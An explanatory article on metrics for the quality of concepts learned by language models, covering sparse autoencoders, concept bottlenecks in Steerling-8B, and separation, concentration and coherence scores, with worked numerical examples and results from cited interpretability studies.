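# Metrics for the quality of concepts learned by neural networks

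## What a learned concept is and what can be graded

Concept quality metrics are numerical scores for the ideas that a neural network appears to have learned. They belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks. Methods that extract candidate concepts from a language model return tens or hundreds of thousands of them, far more than anyone can read, so researchers score each one with software, often another language model. The score is based only on some numbers from the network, a short list of words and usually a name.

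### Neurons, directions and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each number is the activation of one neuron. The whole list is a vector, *h*, which has a component along any direction, not just along the axes that the neurons define. A feature is a single neuron or direction whose activation we can measure on any input. The concept is the idea that people take the feature to represent, such as British spelling, and the label is the short name or description they give it.

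Single neurons are a convenient place to look for concepts because finding them takes no further work, but most don't correspond to one clear concept. Guide Labs, a company that builds language models with concepts designed in, picked random neuron directions in three openly available models and listed the vocabulary items most strongly associated with each. The list for one direction in the model Phi-4 included "ingles", "backpage", "grab", "Exchange" and "fad". The company has an alternative to promote and showed only six such lists, but the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things is an old one. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more things than it has separate directions for and so packs them into overlapping ones.

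A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to unpack them after the fact. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of a finished model. In the form that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give, it has two steps:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns *h* into a much longer vector *a*. The function σ and a penalty in training keep nearly all entries of *a* at zero, and the decoder rebuilds *h* from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of *a* is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. The training doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so its features have no labels.

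Designers of a concept bottleneck instead choose the concepts before training. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 for classifiers. The network first scores its input on a set of concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those scores alone, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. This requires training data with concept labels as well as correct answers. No list of named concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so later versions add unnamed concepts to capture the rest.

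### Two lists of tokens

People and graders alike usually meet a feature through a list of tokens. Two quite different lists go by similar names.

Top-activating tokens describe a feature's input side. To find them, one runs a large body of text through the model, records the feature's activation at every token, and keeps the tokens with the highest activations. The result depends on the text, so an empty list may reflect the dataset rather than the feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) worked with SAEs in which up to 29 percent of features had never fired on the reference dataset. When they tested a sample of these "dead" features on inputs written to activate them, 62 percent fired in SAEs trained on the model's main vector *h*, but only 9 percent did in SAEs trained on the output of one of its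 sublayers.

Promoted tokens describe the output side, and they need no text at all. At its last step a language model multiplies its vector by an output matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gives every token a score (a logit). Higher scores mean higher probabilities. To see what a feature contributes, one multiplies its direction by the same matrix and keeps the *k* highest results. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write this, for a concept *c* with direction $K_c$, as

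$$T_k(c) = \text{TopK}(W K_c)$$

In an invented example, a model has two dimensions and four tokens, and the feature's direction is (2, 1). The rows of *W* are (3, 1) for "colour", (2, 2) for "favour", (1, −1) for "color" and (−1, 0) for "table". Multiplying each row by the direction entry by entry and adding gives 7, 6, 1 and −2, so with *k* = 2 the promoted tokens are "colour" and "favour". For SAE features, Arad and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues first pass the direction through the model's final normalisation step; otherwise the method is the same. The method cannot capture anything the vocabulary cannot express, such as a feature that tracks position in a sentence.

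The two lists can disagree because, in an SAE, the encoder determines when a feature fires and the decoder determines what it adds. Liu and Deng point out that a feature may be readable on one side but not the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. Anyone who saw only its top-activating tokens would call it a business feature. The two sides make sense together, since the feature pushes the model towards war terms used in commercial and social settings, such as "trade war" or "bidding war".

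Such splits are common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They judged 41 pairs similar. In 23 pairs, the output description was a broader version of the input one. Another 23 pairs were complementary, as business and war are, and 13 had no clear relation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found that input and output meanings were not equivalent in 70.7 percent of the features they examined. Both studies looked only at features whose descriptions had passed tests on both the input and output sides, so their figures are not rates for features in general.

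Arad and colleagues computed the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that also appear among the 20 tokens it promotes most. This overlap tended to be high in the first half of Gemma 2's layers and fell to almost nothing in the last third. One late feature, which promotes "hair", "Hair" and "hairs", has an overlap of zero. A grader that sees only promoted tokens is therefore grading what a feature does to the output, without direct evidence about when the feature fires.

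### Steerling-8B and four of its concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that Guide Labs released in February 2026, supplies the examples. It has a concept bottleneck just before the output matrix. There the model splits its vector into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of the directions of about 33,000 known concepts. Guide Labs used software to annotate passages of the training text with these concepts, and trained the model to predict the annotations. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is a weighted sum of the directions of about 100,000 discovered concepts, which had no annotations. Training pushed these concepts to reproduce what the known concepts left out of *h* and penalised them for repeating what the known concepts already carried. The weights are activations between 0 and 1, which separate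 small networks compute from *h*. Here too, the networks determine when a concept fires, while its direction determines what it promotes.

The residual, ε, is what remains of *h* after subtracting the other two parts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version without a residual, in which every prediction had to go through concepts. With the residual, the three parts add up to *h* by definition, even if the concepts are poor, so the exact sum is not evidence of the concepts' quality.

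Guide Labs labelled the discovered concepts last. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the method, which is to compute a concept's promoted tokens and, if they share a recognisable theme, name the concept after it. The company published 50 such concepts, nearly all with 18 promoted tokens. It did not explain how it chose them, so they illustrate what the model contains but may not be typical.

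| Label | Promoted tokens, grouped by kind |
|---|---|
| British vs American English | *-our*: favour, colour, flavour, behaviour; *-ise* and *-yse*: practise, realise, recognise, minimise, organise, utilise, analyse; other: maths, modelling, whilst, centre, ageing, defence, catalogue |
| Month Names | all twelve months, January to December; also Nikon, Rated, Modified, Original, Date, Selected |
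| Negation Meets Commerce | negations: hasn, wasn, hadn, haven, Isn, isn, weren, didn; other: businesses, wonderful, saves, valuable, sustainable, stores, affordable, supermarket, consumers, delicious |
| Open Parenthesis Variants | alone or doubled: `(` `((`; after another mark: `[(` `{(` `!(`; before other marks: `([]` `(_.` `(&` `(!` `([` `(#` `(~` `(*` `(@` `(;` `(++` `(-` `($` |

Fragments such as "hasn" are the first parts of contractions, which the tokeniser splits at the apostrophe. The six words among the months that are not month names look like words from photo data or a web listing. Perhaps month names appeared in such text often enough for the model to associate them with these words, but we cannot confirm this from the list alone.

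### A good concept, a fitting label, a concept in use

Each of these entries can be graded on whether the concept is a good one, whether its label fits, and whether the model uses it. An entry can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

A good concept is, roughly, one recognisable idea with clear boundaries. Open Parenthesis Variants is a good example because all 18 tokens contain an opening parenthesis. Negation Meets Commerce is a poor one because it combines contractions and shopping words, which have no evident connection. Guide Labs' own quality scores are mostly attempts to measure this. It computed some of them from the model's numbers, and a language model assigned others.

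Yet Negation Meets Commerce has an excellent label, because it describes both halves of an odd mixture and a person who read only the label would predict the list quite well. Month Names is what most people would call a better concept, but its label is worse because it leaves a third of the tokens unexplained. The British list has a milder labeling problem. Its label mentions American English, but the list contains no American spellings, and "whilst" and "maths" are differences in word choice more than in spelling. A score that doesn't separate the concept from its label would rate a muddled concept too high because its label is accurate, or a good concept too low because its label is careless.

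The value of checking a concept's label against the tokens it promotes depends on where the label came from. Guide Labs wrote the labels for discovered concepts from those same tokens, so the check is a weak test. Labels for known concepts existed before the model, and Madsen and colleagues note that no part of the training objective directly ties such a concept's direction to the words that express it, so a match is a real finding. They also describe leakage, in which a label is right but incomplete. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. The model's arithmetic with that variable can be entirely correct while the label misleads anyone who relies on it.

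Whether a model uses a concept depends on what happens when the model runs. In Steerling-8B, a concept adds its activation, multiplied by the number from the output matrix, to a token's score. In the toy model above, that number was 7 for "colour", so the feature adds 6.3 to the score of "colour" at an activation of 0.9, but only 0.007 at an activation of 0.001. The promoted tokens are the same in both cases, so the list of them can look perfect even for a concept that hardly ever activates. Evidence that information about a concept is present in the model doesn't show that the model uses it either. Madsen and colleagues make this argument about probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. A probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects.

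### Reliability and validity

Whether a score answers any of these questions needs to be tested, and psychologists use two criteria for this, reliability and validity. A score is reliable if it stays the same when the grading is repeated by the same grader on another day, by a different grader, or on a slightly different sample of tokens. It is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, a grader that was supposed to measure clarity but actually counted capital letters would return the same number every time without measuring clarity.

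Since nobody has a true value of "concept quality" to compare against, the case for validity has to be indirect. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing, preferably ones that work by a different method. Discriminant validity is the absence of agreement with measures of something else. (Madsen and colleagues use "validity" in a separate technical sense, for interventions that stay within conditions the model met in training.)

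In work on SAE features, Liu and colleagues had one language model grade explanations of how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs, then gave a second model the same evidence and rules. The two agreed on 80.4 percent of pass-or-fail decisions, which is middling reliability across graders. Two people also rated 40 of the features without seeing the model's scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, and their pass-or-fail verdicts matched the model's on 38 and 37 of the 40 features. This is convergent evidence, though from a small sample.

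Liu and Deng compared a language model's judgements with a classifier that uses only three numbers from the model's weights and sorts features into those whose top tokens belong together and those whose tokens do not. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.83. The design put equal numbers of features on each side of the classifier's line, which makes $p_e$ one half, so the two methods agreed on about 92 percent of features.

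The two methods differ enough that their agreement counts as convergent evidence. But one of the classifier's three numbers measures how similarly the top tokens are spelled. If the language model also responded partly to spelling, the two would agree just as well, and a list such as "http", "HTTP", "https" would pass both tests mainly because its tokens are spelled alike. Ruling this out requires a discriminant test that compares lists of differently spelled tokens with a shared meaning to lists of similarly spelled tokens with unrelated meanings.

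## Separation and concentration of a concept's top tokens

Guide Labs computes three scores from the model's own numbers (separation, concentration and coherence) and combines them in a harmonic mean. Separation and concentration need only the logits that a concept's direction gives to the tokens, whereas coherence depends on what the tokens mean. The company describes a concept as having high separation if it pushes certain tokens well above all the others, and high concentration if most of that push goes to a few tokens.

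Guide Labs does not appear to have published a formula for separation or concentration. Madsen and colleagues define four interpretability metrics for Steerling-8B, and neither is among them. The page for the public code package, *Steerling*, describes an inference-only release for generating text, attributing predictions to concepts and steering, and does not mention concept scoring. Guide Labs also shows results only for the combined score, so readers cannot recover the formulas from them. The versions below are standard statistics that fit the company's description. Several others would fit too, and they rank concepts differently even in a vocabulary of eight tokens.

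### Separation as a gap in standard deviations

Write $\ell_v$ for the logit that a concept's direction gives to token *v*. A natural measure of separation is the average of the *k* highest logits minus the average of all of them, in units of their standard deviation *s*:

$$\text{sep}_k = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{top }k} - \bar{\ell}}{s}$$

Suppose concept A gives one of the eight tokens a logit of 6 and the rest 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 1.98, so with *k* = 1 the separation is (6 − 0.75) / 1.98 = 2.65. Concept B gives four tokens a logit of 3 and the rest 0. Its average and standard deviation are both 1.5, and its separation is 1.

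With *k* = 4, the order reverses. Three of A's top four logits are now zeros, which lowers its separation to 0.38, while B's stays at 1. Choosing *k* therefore means deciding in advance how many tokens a good concept should promote.

Doubling all of B's logits doesn't change its separation, because the gap and the standard deviation both double. If a concept raises *m* tokens equally in a vocabulary of *V* and leaves the rest at zero, its separation for any *k* up to *m* is $\sqrt{(V-m)/m}$, however high the raised logits are. In this idealised case, separation depends only on how many tokens the concept promotes, which is what concentration is supposed to measure. In a real vocabulary, the other logits vary too and account for most of *s*, so separation also depends on how high the promoted logits are.

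Real concept directions also lower the logits of some tokens. When Madsen and colleagues tried to suppress a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its logits, they raised unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because the direction had given those words negative logits. They now subtract only the positive logits. A separation score still includes the negative ones. If concept A also gave one token a logit of −6, its separation would fall from 2.65 to 2, although it would promote the same token as before.

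### Concentration as low entropy

To measure how peaked the preference is, one can turn the logits into shares that add up to 1 with the softmax function, $p_v = e^{\ell_v} / \sum_w e^{\ell_w}$, and compute their entropy. Entropy is zero when one token has everything and reaches its maximum, ln *V*, when all tokens have equal shares. Dividing by the maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1:

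$$\text{conc} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v}{\ln V}$$

For concept A, $e^6$ is about 403 and the seven zeros contribute 1 each, so the promoted token gets 403/410, or 98 percent. The entropy is 0.12 out of a maximum of ln 8 = 2.08, so the concentration is 0.94. For B, each promoted token gets 24 percent, the entropy is 1.58, and the concentration is 0.24.

Yet B could be the better concept. Its four tokens might be "colour", "favour", "flavour" and "behaviour", which form a real word family, while A's single token might be a fragment of a web address. The formula penalises B for having four tokens. However strongly B promotes them, the entropy cannot fall below ln 4, so the score cannot exceed 1 − ln 4 / ln 8, or one third. The penalty is smaller in a large vocabulary. In Steerling-8B, which has 100,281 tokens, a concept that promotes twelve month names equally could score as high as 0.78.

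Concentration also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling B's logits from 3 to 6 leaves its direction and its list of promoted tokens unchanged, but raises its concentration from 0.24 to 0.33 because the softmax exaggerates larger gaps.

Two common alternatives avoid entropy. The Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, sorts the shares from smallest to largest and computes

$$G = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} (2i - V - 1)\, p_{(i)}$$

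It is 0 when all shares are equal and (*V* − 1)/*V* when one token has a share of 1. The top-*k* share is the sum of the *k* largest shares.

| Score | A | B | B, logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, *k* = 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separation, *k* = 4 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concentration from entropy | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Gini index | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Top-1 share | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
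| Top-4 share | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The top-4 share is nearly the same for A and B, which seems right if both are good concepts, but only because *k* happens to match the size of B's family. Computing the Gini index from the logits themselves, with negative ones set to zero and the rest rescaled to sum to 1, removes its dependence on scale. B then scores 0.50 both before and after doubling, still below A's 0.875.

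### Three kinds of concept in a full-sized vocabulary

The eight-token example shows the arithmetic, but in a real vocabulary a promoted token competes with far more tokens. The next example uses three invented concepts in a vocabulary the size of Steerling-8B's. It assumes that the logits of the tokens a concept does not promote are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

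In this example, a one-token detector gives one token a logit of 10, and a broad grammatical class, such as modal verbs, gives 18 tokens a logit of 10. A rare topic has few words of its own in the vocabulary, because tokenisers split uncommon words into pieces that other words share. It gives 5 tokens a logit of 10 and another 200 a logit of 5. The baseline is a random direction, which has only the scatter.

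| Concept | Separation, *k* = 1 | Separation, *k* = 18 | Concentration | Concentration, all logits × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token detector | 10.0 | 4.2 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical class | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Rare topic | 9.7 | 6.2 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Random direction | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The random direction's separation is far from zero because some of 100,000 random numbers are bound to be large. A top token four standard deviations above the average is therefore unremarkable. With *k* = 18, the one-token detector's separation is only slightly above chance, because 17 of its top 18 tokens are noise. With *k* = 1, all three concepts have almost the same separation.

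Multiplying the logits by 1.5 reverses the order of the three concepts by concentration. At the original scale, the detector's single token has a weight of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while some 100,000 other tokens have an average weight of 1.6. The detector's token therefore gets only 12 percent of the total weight, whereas the 18 modal verbs together get 71 percent. At the larger scale, the detector's token gets 91 percent, the other tokens have little effect, and the concept with the smallest family ranks as the most concentrated.

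Madsen and colleagues met a similar problem of scale in steering, where they add a concept's direction to the model's vectors to push its output towards the concept. The same strength moved the logits more for some concepts than for others. They therefore shrink each direction $K_c$ to unit length, $e_c$, and set its strength γ so that its largest effect on any token equals a fixed target τ:

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_v\, e_c^{\top} W_v}$$

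Rescaling every direction in this way before applying the softmax would stop long directions from looking more concentrated than short ones, but the ranking would still depend on the scale chosen. The three concepts in the table already share a highest logit, 10 in one column and 15 in the other, yet their order differs between the columns. A published concentration score is therefore hard to interpret unless the scale is also reported.

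The tokeniser also affects both scores. Guide Labs lists a discovered concept called The Definite Article Everywhere, whose 18 promoted tokens are all forms of "the", with or without capitals, a leading space, a full stop, a bracket or an underscore. A person would call this concept as narrow as possible, but an entropy formula scores it like a class of 18 different words. The same concept would have a higher concentration under a tokeniser that stored capitals and punctuation separately.

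Neither score depends on which tokens a direction promotes. Replacing the 18 tokens of Month Names with 18 unrelated words would not change separation or concentration if the logits stayed the same. Negation Meets Commerce, the mixture of contractions and shopping words, could therefore outscore a list of related words. High values are evidence that a direction strongly and selectively prefers certain tokens, but not that those tokens belong together. Low concentration is even weaker evidence about a concept's quality, since it may come from a muddled concept, a large word family or a short direction.

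### Separation between concepts

Other researchers use "separation" to mean how well a model keeps different concepts apart. Measuring this requires at least two concepts, and usually examples that people have labelled. A feature can have high separation in the first sense and none in this one. For example, two duplicate features that both promote British spellings would each separate those spellings well from the rest of the vocabulary, but the features would not be separated from each other.

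Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure it neuron by neuron. They take texts that belong to *k* labelled concepts and record how a neuron's activations are distributed for each one, giving distributions $f_1$ to $f_k$. They average these into a mixture *M* and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the entropy *H* of the mixture minus the average entropy of its parts. A square root and a rescaling put the result between 0 and 1:

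$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and is on for 90 percent of sports texts and 10 percent of business texts. In an equal mixture of the two, the neuron is on half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. Within each topic the entropy is 0.47 bits, so *D* is the square root of 1 − 0.47, or 0.73. If the rates were 60 and 40 percent instead, *D* would be 0.17. A layer's score is the average over its neurons.

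By this measure, SAE features scored higher than the neurons of Gemma 2, the model they came from, on all five datasets. On DBpedia, whose texts fall into 14 classes, the score rose from 0.405 for the model's neurons to 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. The gain was smallest on a dataset of emotions, where the larger SAE raised the score from 0.322 to 0.446. Fereidouni and colleagues also compared the 80 most active neurons for each concept. On a dataset of parts of speech, all the concepts shared about 38 percent of these neurons in the model and about 18 percent in the smaller SAE.

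The method may overstate the quality of SAE features because it gives a neuron the full score of 1 whenever all its activations belong to a single concept. A feature that fired on only one text would score 1. SAE training makes features fire rarely, so part of the gain could reflect rarity more than a clean division between concepts.

The separability score is still useful for predicting how selectively a concept can be erased. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one concept at a time by damping activations, and measured selectivity as the loss of accuracy on that concept minus the average loss on the others. Selectivity correlated with the separability score at 0.77 for methods that damp neurons partially and 0.66 for a method that switches them off. These correlations pool SAEs with ordinary neurons. SAEs tend to do better on both measures, so some of the correlation may come from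 the difference between the two groups, and it is unclear how well the score would predict selectivity within either one.

In computer vision, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, work with vectors instead of single neurons. For each image they find the weighted combination of a layer's channels that best picks out an object such as a car. A concept is then a cloud of such vectors, one per image. They adapt the Dunn index, an old measure of how well clusters separate, and divide the smallest distance between a concept $C_i$ and any other concept by the average distance within it:

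$$\text{Sep}(C_i) = \frac{\min_{x \in C_i,\; y \notin C_i} \lVert x - y \rVert}{\text{mean}_{x \neq x' \in C_i} \lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

A version for two concepts divides the smallest distance between them by the largest distance between any two vectors in the combined set.

One example can sharply lower a concept's separation. If three cars are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and two trucks are at 5 and 6, the smallest distance between the groups is 3 and the average distance among the cars is 4/3. The cars' separation is the ratio of these distances, 2.25. Adding a third truck at 2.5 reduces it to 0.375. Labelling errors can have the same effect, and Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that such errors are a prominent cause of apparent confusion between concepts. If annotators mark the same vehicle as both a car and a truck, its two vectors nearly coincide and the separation falls almost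 to zero, regardless of what the network has learned.

The distance between concept centres, $\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert$, where μ is the average of a concept's vectors, is steadier. In the same example, the extra truck reduces it only from 4.5 to 3.5. But it does not measure how widely each concept's vectors spread, and the average can lie where there are no examples. Mikriukov and colleagues found that the vectors for cars split into groups of near, middle-distance and distant cars, so a single centre describes none of the groups well. When they grouped the vectors from one layer of DETR, an object detector, without using the labels, one group mixed bicycles with motorcycles and another mixed capybaras with bears. Such mixed groups are more informative than a single distance because they show which concepts the network confuses.

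Madsen and colleagues measure separation between two whole groups of concepts. Their independence loss compares the known part of Steerling-8B's vector with the discovered part over many tokens. With Φ and Ψ as matrices that hold one row per token for the known and discovered parts, after subtracting the averages, it is

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{\lVert \Psi^{\top}\Phi \rVert_F^2}{d^2(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *d* is the length of the vectors, and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the product. Zero means that the two parts have no linear relation. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted by extrapolating from smaller models by computing power, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by an extrapolation that treated model size and training data separately. The loss also depends on scale, so doubling the discovered part would quadruple the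 loss without changing the information in that part.

The loss was more useful as a warning during training. It stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply to about 2.7 in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules that became harder at the same time. The model had to predict text with most of its tokens hidden, and it relied increasingly on its own concept predictions instead of the correct ones.

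### Concentration of a concept on few features

"Concentration" has a second sense as well. In place of asking how many tokens one feature promotes, one can ask how many features a model needs for one concept. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, do this with the same entropy. For a labelled concept *c*, they average the activation of each feature *j* over the relevant examples and divide by the total, which gives shares $B_{c,j}$. They then compute

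$$\text{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\Big(-\sum_j B_{c,j} \ln B_{c,j}\Big), \qquad \text{Top1C}(c) = \max_j B_{c,j}$$

The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of features. If a concept's average activations on three features are 8, 1 and 1, their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the top-1 share is 0.8 and the effective number is 1.9. Applied to tokens, the same formula gives 1.1 for concept A and 4.8 for concept B. These values are easier to interpret than 0.94 and 0.24.

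Yang and colleagues tested six concepts, such as birth date, employer and university, on questions about invented people, using the small model GPT-2. An ordinary SAE spread each concept over hundreds to thousands of features, with a top-1 share near zero. AlignSAE reserves one feature for each concept and trains that feature with labels. Its effective number of features per concept was close to 1 from the middle layers onwards.

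The comparison favors AlignSAE. As written, its formula sums over only the six reserved features, so its effective number cannot exceed 6, even if the concept also spreads to the 10,000 unreserved ones. Training also directly rewards AlignSAE for putting each concept on its own feature, so a value near 1 is mostly evidence that the training worked.

A swap test gives better evidence that the reserved features represent their concepts. Yang and colleagues asked the model for one fact, such as a person's birth date, while adding the direction of another concept's feature, such as university. When they added the direction at layer 6, the model gave the correct answer for the substituted concept, such as the person's university, in about 85 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent at layer 0. At five times the best strength, success at layer 6 fell to 23 percent, though most of the failures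 were still answers of the right type, such as the wrong university.

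## Coherence of the top tokens

Coherence, the third of Guide Labs' scores, measures how similar in meaning the top tokens are. Software usually estimates this similarity by comparing the vectors that a language model uses for the tokens or by counting how often the tokens appear near each other in text.

### Cosine similarity of embeddings

The vector that stands for a token is its embedding. The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

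$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 4, and both vectors have length √5, so the cosine similarity is 4/5.

A list of *k* tokens with embeddings $e_1$ to $e_k$ contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Its coherence is the average cosine over all of them:

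$$\text{coh}_{\cos} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Three tokens whose pairs have cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 have a coherence score of 0.5, the mean of the three. Whether that is high depends on the embeddings. In some embeddings, nearly all vectors point partly in the same direction, so even unrelated words have a clearly positive cosine. A score therefore needs to be compared with the average for tokens picked at random from the same vocabulary.

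### Co-occurrence in a corpus

An older approach, developed for topic models, is to count which words appear together. A topic model takes a collection of documents and produces topics, each of which assigns a probability to every word. People try to name a topic by reading its ten or so most probable words, much as they do with promoted tokens.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, trace how the field came to score these lists automatically. Developers at first judged a topic model by how well it predicted unseen text. In 2009, Chang and colleagues found that models which did better on this test tended to have topics that people found worse. Researchers then looked for a score that would agree with people, and most settled on normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words *a* and *b* it is

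$$\text{NPMI}(a, b) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\ln P(a, b)}$$

Here *P*(*a*) is the fraction of text windows that contain *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the fraction that contain both words. A window is often ten words long. The numerator is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance. Dividing by −ln *P*(*a*, *b*) keeps the result between −1, for words that never appear together, and 1, for words that only appear together. The score of a list is the sum or average over its word pairs.

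Suppose that 20 of 1,000 windows contain "trade" and 20 contain "war". If the words occurred independently, we would expect 0.4 windows to contain both. If 10 do, the numerator is ln(0.01/0.0004) = 3.22, the denominator is 4.61, and the NPMI is 0.70. If only one window contains both, the NPMI is 0.13.

These numbers depend on the corpus and the window length, details that papers often omit. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence than earlier models. Only ten stated which corpus the counts came from, and none had asked people to judge the topics systematically. The evidence that NPMI matches human judgments came from older, non-neural models.

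To test whether NPMI still agreed with human judgments, Hoyle and colleagues trained one classical and two neural topic models on Wikipedia articles and on *New York Times* articles, and took fifty topics from each model. At least fifteen crowdworkers per topic either rated how related its top words were, on a three-point scale, or tried to spot a word planted among them. A neural model called D-VAE scored clearly higher on NPMI than the other two models. People were better at spotting the planted word in D-VAE's topics, but they gave the classical model's topics higher ratings.

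Across individual topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the average rating was between 0.34 and 0.48 when the counts came from a large reference corpus or the training texts. The correlation with results on the planted-word task was between 0.27 and 0.43. Hoyle and colleagues also drew pairs of random sets of fifty topics, treated each set as the output of a different model, and tested whether the two sets differed. Between 31 and 48 percent of the significant differences in NPMI had no counterpart in the human scores. For the best alternative measure, also based on co-occurrence, the rate was 19 percent.

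NPMI and human ratings disagree on some individual topics. One topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings tables, such as "6mo", "otc", "qtr" and "outst". Its NPMI was 0.56, the highest of the listed examples, but its average human rating was only 1.6 out of 3. Another, with "medicaid", "medicare", "hospitals", "welfare", "uninsured" and "patients", had an NPMI of 0.13 and a rating of 2.8. Abbreviations in a table always appear together, whereas an article about health care need not use two of those words within ten words of each other. NPMI was also higher for topics whose words fewer people knew. Crowdworkers reported knowing the words about 70 percent of the time for D-VAE, compared with more than 90 percent for the other two models. Excluding answers from people who did not know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

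The same thing could happen with promoted tokens. Month Names includes some that a reader finds puzzling, such as "Nikon" and "Modified". If they are there because photo listings print them next to dates, they would also tend to appear near month names in web text, and so would get high NPMI scores.

### Coherence as a measure of readability

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) adapted coherence from topics to concepts inside language models. They wanted an estimate of readability, or how well people can understand a concept, that required few resources, and they computed it separately for the input and output sides. For the input side, they collected the tokens with the highest activations, together with the surrounding words whose removal affected those activations most, and kept the top ten. For the output side, they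 replaced the model's internal vector with the concept's direction and took the tokens to which the model then assigned the highest probability.

They compared four measures of similarity between tokens. Two use embeddings, one the cosine and the other the distance between the vectors with its sign reversed. The other two use co-occurrence, with a small constant ε to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

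$$\text{UCI}(a, b) = \ln\frac{P(a, b) + \varepsilon}{P(a)\,P(b)}, \qquad \text{UMass}(a, b) = \ln\frac{P(a, b) + \varepsilon}{P(b)}$$

UCI is the numerator of NPMI apart from the constant. UMass asks how often *a* appears given that *b* does.

The main experiment used 100 single neurons and 100 SAE features from the middle of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Three people rated each of these 200 concepts from 1 to 5, once for its inputs and once for its outputs. They agreed well, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.77 for inputs and 0.75 for outputs. (Kendall's τ is the share of concept pairs that two raters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.) The table gives the rank correlations between automatic scores and human ratings. For the score in the last row, GPT-4 describes a concept from example texts and then predicts its activations from the description.

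| Automatic score | Human rating, input side | Human rating, output side |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, input tokens | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Distance, input tokens | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Cosine, output tokens | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Distance, output tokens | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 description score | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Li and colleagues recommend cosine as a substitute for human ratings in large studies. It costs almost nothing, whereas the GPT-4 score cost them about a dollar per concept. Cosine isn't clearly more accurate on the input side, though, where GPT-4 is slightly ahead by ordinary (Pearson) correlation, at 0.70 against 0.68. GPT-4's weak result on the output side is unsurprising because it was given only input-side evidence. Like those of Fereidouni and colleagues, these correlations pool SAE features with neurons. They may be too high as a result, because the SAE features did better on every measure, including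 the human ratings.

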